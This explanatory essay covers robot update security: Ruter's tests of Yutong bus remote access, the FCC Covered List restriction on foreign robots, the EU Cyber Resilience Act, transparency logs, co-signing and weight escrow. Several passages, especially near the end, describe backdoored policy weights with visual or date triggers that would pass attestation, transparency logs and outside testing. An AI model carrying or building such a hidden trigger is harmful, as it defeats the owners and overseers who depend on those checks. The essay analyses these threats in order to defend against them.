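An owner may have a good reason to install different software on a robot they bought, but the robot will then fail attestation, and the maker could respond by refusing repairs or switching off the robot's cloud services. Attestation shows only whether the software is on an approved list, not whether a change is an improvement or an attack, so it matters a great deal who writes the list.

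Reports also reveal private information about a robot's owner. A permanent key identifies the robot, the time and network address of each report suggest where the robot is and when it is switched on, and a full log lists every program, perhaps including one that helps someone take medicine. A site can keep most of this private by running its own verifier and passing on only the verdict. TPMs also support a kind of anonymous signature, which shows that a report comes from a genuine chip without showing which one. This would work well for counting how many home robots have installed a fix, but it wouldn't help a warehouse find the one robot with the unknown hash.

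### A known hash and unknown behaviour

Even perfect attestation would show only that a robot is running the release its maker approved. Every car with Waymo's August 2025 software could have passed an attestation check while it was driving around stopped school buses. A policy with a backdoor gives the expected hash whether or not the blue cup that triggers it is on the table.

Calibration leaves a similar but smaller gap. The verifier can check that a robot's stored calibration values are within the manifest's tolerance, but only a physical test can show that they still match the joints.

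Attestation can tie test results to the weights that produced them. A protected computer loads the weights, hashes them, runs a fixed set of tests and signs the hash together with the score. A buyer then knows that the maker didn't test one policy and ship another. Schnabl and colleagues proposed this for AI safety benchmarks in *Attestable Audits* (2025), partly so that an auditor could test a model without receiving its weights or revealing the test questions.

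For robots, attesting test scores would work best with simulator tests, because everything that affects the score is inside the computer. In a hardware trial, someone still has to vouch for the dummy, the lighting and the person who recorded whether the arm stopped. An attested score also can't make up for a missing test. If none of the scenes contains a crouching person, the robot may fail to detect one even though the signature is valid and the hash matches.

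## Giving regulators, owners and outsiders a check on the manufacturer

Signatures, tests and attestation all rely on the manufacturer, which holds the keys, chooses the tests and usually writes the list of approved hashes. If the manufacturer is careless or a government pressures it, a harmful update can pass every check.

A check on the manufacturer protects against it only if the manufacturer can't switch the check off. That is a problem for any check that runs on the robot, because the manufacturer wrote the robot's software. A Norwegian bus operator avoided this problem by putting its check outside the bus.

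### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding county, took two electric buses into an isolated site inside a mountain. One was a new model from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. The project was called "Lion Cage", according to Bus-News' *Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses*.

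Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* found that the VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, but that the manufacturer of the Yutong bus had direct access to it for updates and diagnostics. Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could, in theory, stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras on both buses were offline, so nobody could use them to watch passengers remotely.

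Ruter's account doesn't describe anyone stopping a bus this way, either in the test or before it. Fortune (2025) reported that Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses, also said nobody could drive them remotely. The Danish operator Movia cited Norwegian university advisers who had found that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. Movia added that the advisers saw a problem with all vehicles that contain such electronics, not just Chinese ones.

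Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. RSIS (2026) reports that Yutong also said the update system has no physical connection to steering, propulsion or braking.

Some of this disagreement is about wording. Ruter never claimed that Yutong could steer a bus, but a bus that loses battery power will also stop. The remaining question is whether a message from Yutong can cut the power. Testers could settle this by putting a bus back in the mountain, having Yutong's server send it a shutdown command, and checking whether it loses power. Neither side has published such a test.

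Operators also can't easily rely on Yutong's promise to ask for approval, because they have to trust the bus's own software not to install an update before it is approved. Ruter's remedy avoids this problem by using the only connection between the bus's critical systems and the outside world. Ruter can cut that connection, or hold incoming messages and examine an update before it reaches the bus. Ruter said it was putting these measures in place.

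An operator can hold back an update more easily than it can find out what the update does. If Yutong encrypts the file, Ruter may learn only its size and arrival time, and would have to install it on one bus to see its effects. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016, and expects holding and checking updates to get harder because later models will connect their systems more closely. This is harder still for a robot whose policy runs in the cloud, because the robot can't work while somebody holds its messages.

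### The US restriction on foreign-made robots

The US government decided to keep new models out of the market instead. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and equipment on the list can't get it.

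The FCC (2026) explained in a fact sheet that the restriction applies only to new models. Owners may keep their robots, shops may keep selling models the FCC has already authorised, and federal agencies may still buy any model.

The FCC acted on a determination by security agencies that the White House had convened. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes the agencies' reasons. They warned that attackers could manipulate a robot's data and movements through its network connection, and that hostile actors could use robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". They also argued that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy. Their evidence included an incident in which someone remotely accessed as many as 7,000 robots in American homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced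 Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). That number is similar to the number of DJI vacuums Azdoufal accidentally accessed, though those were spread over 24 countries.

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the restriction covers mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) and have a sensor, a data connection and control software. The definition of software expressly includes AI model weights, whether they run on the robot or on a remote server. The restriction does not cover fixed industrial arms or road vehicles, and drones have their own entry on the list.

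A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the US and US parts account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid assembled in Texas from $20,000 of parts, $12,000 (60%) of them American, therefore counts as foreign-produced.

This test is based on where the hardware comes from, not on who can update it. The restriction doesn't apply to robots that a Chinese-owned company builds in Texas from American parts, even if the company signs their updates in Shenzhen. A robot built in Japan is restricted even if an American company writes and signs all its software. The Japanese robot's maker can ask the Department of War for an exemption, called a Conditional Approval, until 1 January 2028. The application form does include a question about where the robot's software comes from.

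### Keeping the channel open until 2029

The listing nearly cut off software updates for robots already in use. Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred makers from changing authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List, and a software update can count as a change. Without an exception, makers could not have sent even security patches to existing robots.

The FCC waived the rule on the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot compatible with other systems. It isn't clear whether new weights that give a robot an extra skill would qualify.

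A maker generally doesn't need to file with the FCC for changes that don't worsen the characteristics it reported when it got its authorisation. The FCC is mainly concerned with radio emissions, and retraining a policy normally doesn't change the radio, so a maker could probably send new weights to every robot in the country without telling the FCC.

The waiver therefore leaves open the update channel that worried the security agencies. Unitree's G1 is still on sale in the US, and a hostile update could reach every connected G1. But closing the channel would have left those robots with flaws that outsiders already know how to exploit. Without the waiver, for example, Unitree might not have been allowed to send American owners its September firmware addressing UniBLEed, which exposes robots to attack over Bluetooth. Owners could reasonably want the FCC to block or allow updates, depending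 on whether they fear Unitree or a nearby attacker more.

The waiver also expires. A robot bought in December 2026 might work for ten years, but its maker has permission to update it for only the first two. DroneXL (2026), writing about a similar waiver for drones, notes that the FCC's engineering office can revoke such permission with a memo, whereas undoing a formal rule would require a public procedure. The office promised in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (FCC, 2026) to recommend a formal rule for drones, routers and similar equipment listed later.

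That rule was still pending in late October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, which also reports the first waiver for a hardware change to an existing robot. The ordinary waiver covers only software, so a maker would probably have to request a separate waiver to replace an old security chip.

### What supporters and critics say

Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the restriction. In *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, Alden argues that forcing makers to keep data in the US would not be enough, because a maker could still withhold updates, switch robots off or take them over. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said on 30 September that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

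Robot makers disagree about the FCC's restriction on foreign robots. *8 Experts Weigh In On The FCC Foreign Robot Ban* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes Gavin Kenneally, who runs the American company Ghost Robotics: "Spyware on Chinese robots inside the US is an active fact." Ghost Robotics competes with the Chinese makers, and its own Vision 60 has three flaws with no reported fix. Samuel Reeves of FORT Robotics thinks the restriction is too broad and needlessly hurts allies. Brad Porter of Cobot calls it a "sensible first step" but says that protecting an industry won't make it a leader.

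Others worry that import limits could hurt research. In *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), the adviser Georg Stieler says American start-ups could lose access to future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. Alden replies that a company or university can still import up to 4,000 robots of each model for testing and development. He also defends an FCC proposal to cut that limit to 40, which is plenty for a security laboratory looking for flaws but too few to repeat the 96-robot training experiment.

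Unitree told investors in July that its future models might not reach the US market, but that its main products remain authorised (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, from the Chinese state-run Global Times). So for now the restriction limits which models Americans can buy more than how many Chinese robots they have.

The restriction should protect against bad updates in a way that better engineering can't, by gradually reducing the number of robots whose makers answer to a foreign government. It offers much less protection against carelessness. SharkNinja is an American company, but its cloud service had much the same flaw as DJI's, and making the vacuums in the United States would not have fixed it.

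### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to most products with software and a data connection, wherever they are built. It covers humanoids and robot vacuums but excludes type-approved road vehicles, so it would not cover Ruter's buses.

One part of the Act, its reporting duty, has been in force since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month of the notification. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act.

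Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027:

- The maker must handle flaws for a support period of at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time than that. A robot with a longer expected life should get longer support.
- Security updates must normally be free and arrive without delay, and each one must stay available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later.
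- Where technically feasible, the maker must send security updates separately from new features.
- Where automatic security updates are appropriate, they are on by default, but the user must be able to opt out and to postpone an update.

The rule about separate updates helps an owner who wants a repair without new behaviour. It works well for a Bluetooth fix but badly for retrained weights, because one training run can change everything the policy does.

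The Act should make careless makers behave better, since they face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to flaws that attackers are using. As far as anyone has reported, tokay0 commanded only vacuums he had bought, so his discovery probably would not have triggered the deadline for SharkNinja. A maker that deliberately sends a hostile update is also unlikely to report itself. Authorities can demand its documents, test its products and order a recall, but they first need a reason to investigate.

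### A public log of every release

A transparency log could give regulators, owners and outsiders a check on the manufacturer. The manufacturer adds the hash of every release to a public record, and robots install only releases whose hashes are in it. The manufacturer would therefore have to publish the hash of even an update it wanted to keep secret.

A robot can't download the whole log every time it updates, so the log's operator sends a short inclusion proof. The log combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one value is left, called the root. In a toy version, combining *a* and *b* means taking the remainder after dividing 5*a* + *b* by 97. Suppose four releases have the hashes 12, 40, 7 and 31:

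- 12 and 40 combine to give 3.
- 7 and 31 combine to give 66.
- 3 and 66 combine to give 81, the root, which the log's operator signs.

To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends the robot 31 and 3. The robot hashes the release itself and gets 7. It combines 7 with 31 to get 66, then 3 with 66 to get 81, which matches the signed root. An unlisted release with the hash 8 would give 71 and then 86, so the robot would reject it. The proof grows slowly, so a log of a million releases needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

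A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log and show the one with the secret release only to its target. Independent witnesses prevent this. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that the log still contains everything it did under the old root, and never signs two conflicting roots. Robots accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

If robots require signatures from three of five witnesses, one dishonest witness can defeat the system by signing two different versions, with two honest witnesses signing one and the other two signing the other. If robots require four signatures, any two sets of signers share at least three witnesses, so at least three would have to be dishonest for both versions to be accepted. However, updates then stop whenever two witnesses are offline.

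Logs already in use differ in who checks them. Sigstore logs each model signature so that a company can spot a rogue insider signing in its name, and it recommends storing the inclusion proof, which shows that the signature was logged, beside the model. Google logs the factory software for its Pixel phones, and an owner can use a computer to check that a phone's software is listed. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones, the phone checks the log automatically and sends its data only to servers whose attested software is listed. Apple also publishes that software for researchers to inspect. Apple's is the best design for a robot whose policy runs in the cloud.

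A log is cheap to run, but it reveals how often a maker releases software and when it makes a special version for a customer. It also helps only if somebody reads it. The hash of a release shows that the release exists, but not what it does.

### A second signature from outside the company

Signing thresholds usually divide the keys among the maker's own staff. A key could also go to an outsider, such as the operator, a testing company or a regulator, with the robot installing only updates that both the maker and the outsider have signed. The outsider could then block an update but couldn't send out software of its own.

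This can stop a bad release before it reaches any robot, if the outsider examines the release. Examination is the main burden. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials, or 1,000 robot-hours, and a month has only about 730 hours. Checking monthly releases this thoroughly would require two robots running just over two-thirds of the time. One tester could do this for all of a maker's customers, but a small warehouse could not do it alone.

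If an outsider must sign every update and it goes bankrupt or loses its key, the robots can't get any more fixes. The maker could name three outsiders and have the robots accept a signature from any one of them, but then it can take every doubtful release to the least careful of the three.

The robot's installer has to enforce the rule, but the maker writes the installer, so a hostile maker could leave a way around the rule. The operator can reduce this risk by also checking for its own signature in a separate gateway, like Ruter's, that the maker doesn't control.

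### Weights held by a third party

In escrow, the maker deposits a copy of something with an independent party, which releases or examines it under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for source code in case a supplier fails. For a robot, the deposit would include the weights, the scaling values, the manifest and enough software to run the policy in a simulator.

An examiner could then repeat the maker's safety tests, or compare two releases after an accident. The examiner could also check whether the robots run the same policy the maker deposited, by comparing the deposited hash with the robots' attestation evidence. Examination won't reliably expose a backdoor, because the examiner doesn't know the trigger.

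Storage costs almost nothing, because ten years of monthly six-gigabyte releases take up 720 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. Security is a larger problem. An escrow company holding the weights of 20 makers would attract thieves, who could also study the weights for weaknesses. The company could keep the weights on an offline machine and let examiners run tests there without taking a copy.

### The right to delay or refuse

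An owner who can postpone an update can let other customers find its faults first. But the owner's robots keep their old flaws in the meantime. Suppose that 1 update in 100 is harmful, and that the chance of its harm staying hidden for *d* days after release is *e*^(−*d*/3). Suppose also that attackers have a 0.05% chance each day of exploiting the flaw that the update fixes. If the two kinds of harm are equally bad, the owner's risk is roughly

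0.05% × *d* + 1% × *e*^(−*d*/3).

In an invented example, installing an update at once carries a 1% risk. Waiting six days cuts the risk to about 0.4%, but waiting 30 days raises it to 1.5%. If attackers are already using the flaw and the daily chance of an attack is 0.5%, a six-day wait raises the risk to about 3%, so the owner should install the fix immediately. A right to delay is therefore better than a policy of always delaying. Refusing updates altogether is worse, because unfixed flaws accumulate.

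A right to refuse an update also means little if the maker can punish the owner for refusing, for example by switching off the cloud service that the robot needs. A refusal affects other people too. The neighbours of an unpatched robot dog may not accept the risk, even if its owner does.

### A hostile update for one customer

Suppose a government orders a maker to disable a port's 60 cargo robots on a chosen day. The maker alters the weights of version 42 so that the robots will stop that day, signs the result with its real keys and sends it only to the port. Every other customer gets the unaltered version 42.

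| Design | Would it reveal the update? | Use with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency log with witnesses | Yes, as a second version 42 that no other customer has; not what it does | Proposal; working for phones, servers and some AI models |
| Second signature | Yes, if the signer compares hashes with other customers or its tests expose the change | Proposal; update standards already allow several keys |
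| Escrow of weights | Yes, if the maker deposited only the ordinary version and somebody compares its hash with the robots' reports | Proposal; common for business source code |
| Right to delay or refuse | Not by itself, because no other customer will find the fault | Partly real: Ruter's buses, and a right to postpone security updates in the EU from December 2027 |

The log is the best of these checks for a single targeted update because it works even if the port has no testing staff. A researcher in another country could notice the extra entry and ask about it. The maker might answer that the port needed a special version for its cranes, which could well be true. The port would therefore still have to ask for an explanation and test the release on one robot, and a right to delay gives it time to do both.

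A careful manufacturer targeting the port would avoid the extra log entry by sending every customer the same file. The weights could contain a backdoor that stops a robot when its camera sees the port's logo. The log would then show one ordinary release, the deposited weights would match, and a tester elsewhere would probably sign the update. The ShadowHammer attackers similarly hid their few real targets among many other computers. The port's best chance of catching such a backdoor is to test each update on its own site, with its own signs on the walls, and to set the test robot's clock forward in case the trigger is a date.

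Even so, the log would have made the attack riskier for the maker. The hostile weights would be on every customer's robots, where any researcher could copy them, and they would stay in the record after the attack. A government that wants to attack one port covertly may not want to leave evidence on 10,000 robots.

None of these measures helps if the maker sends the robots a command to stop. A command isn't a release, so it needs no log entry, second signature or deposit. The port can block it only with something like Ruter's gateway, and only if the robots can work without the maker's servers.
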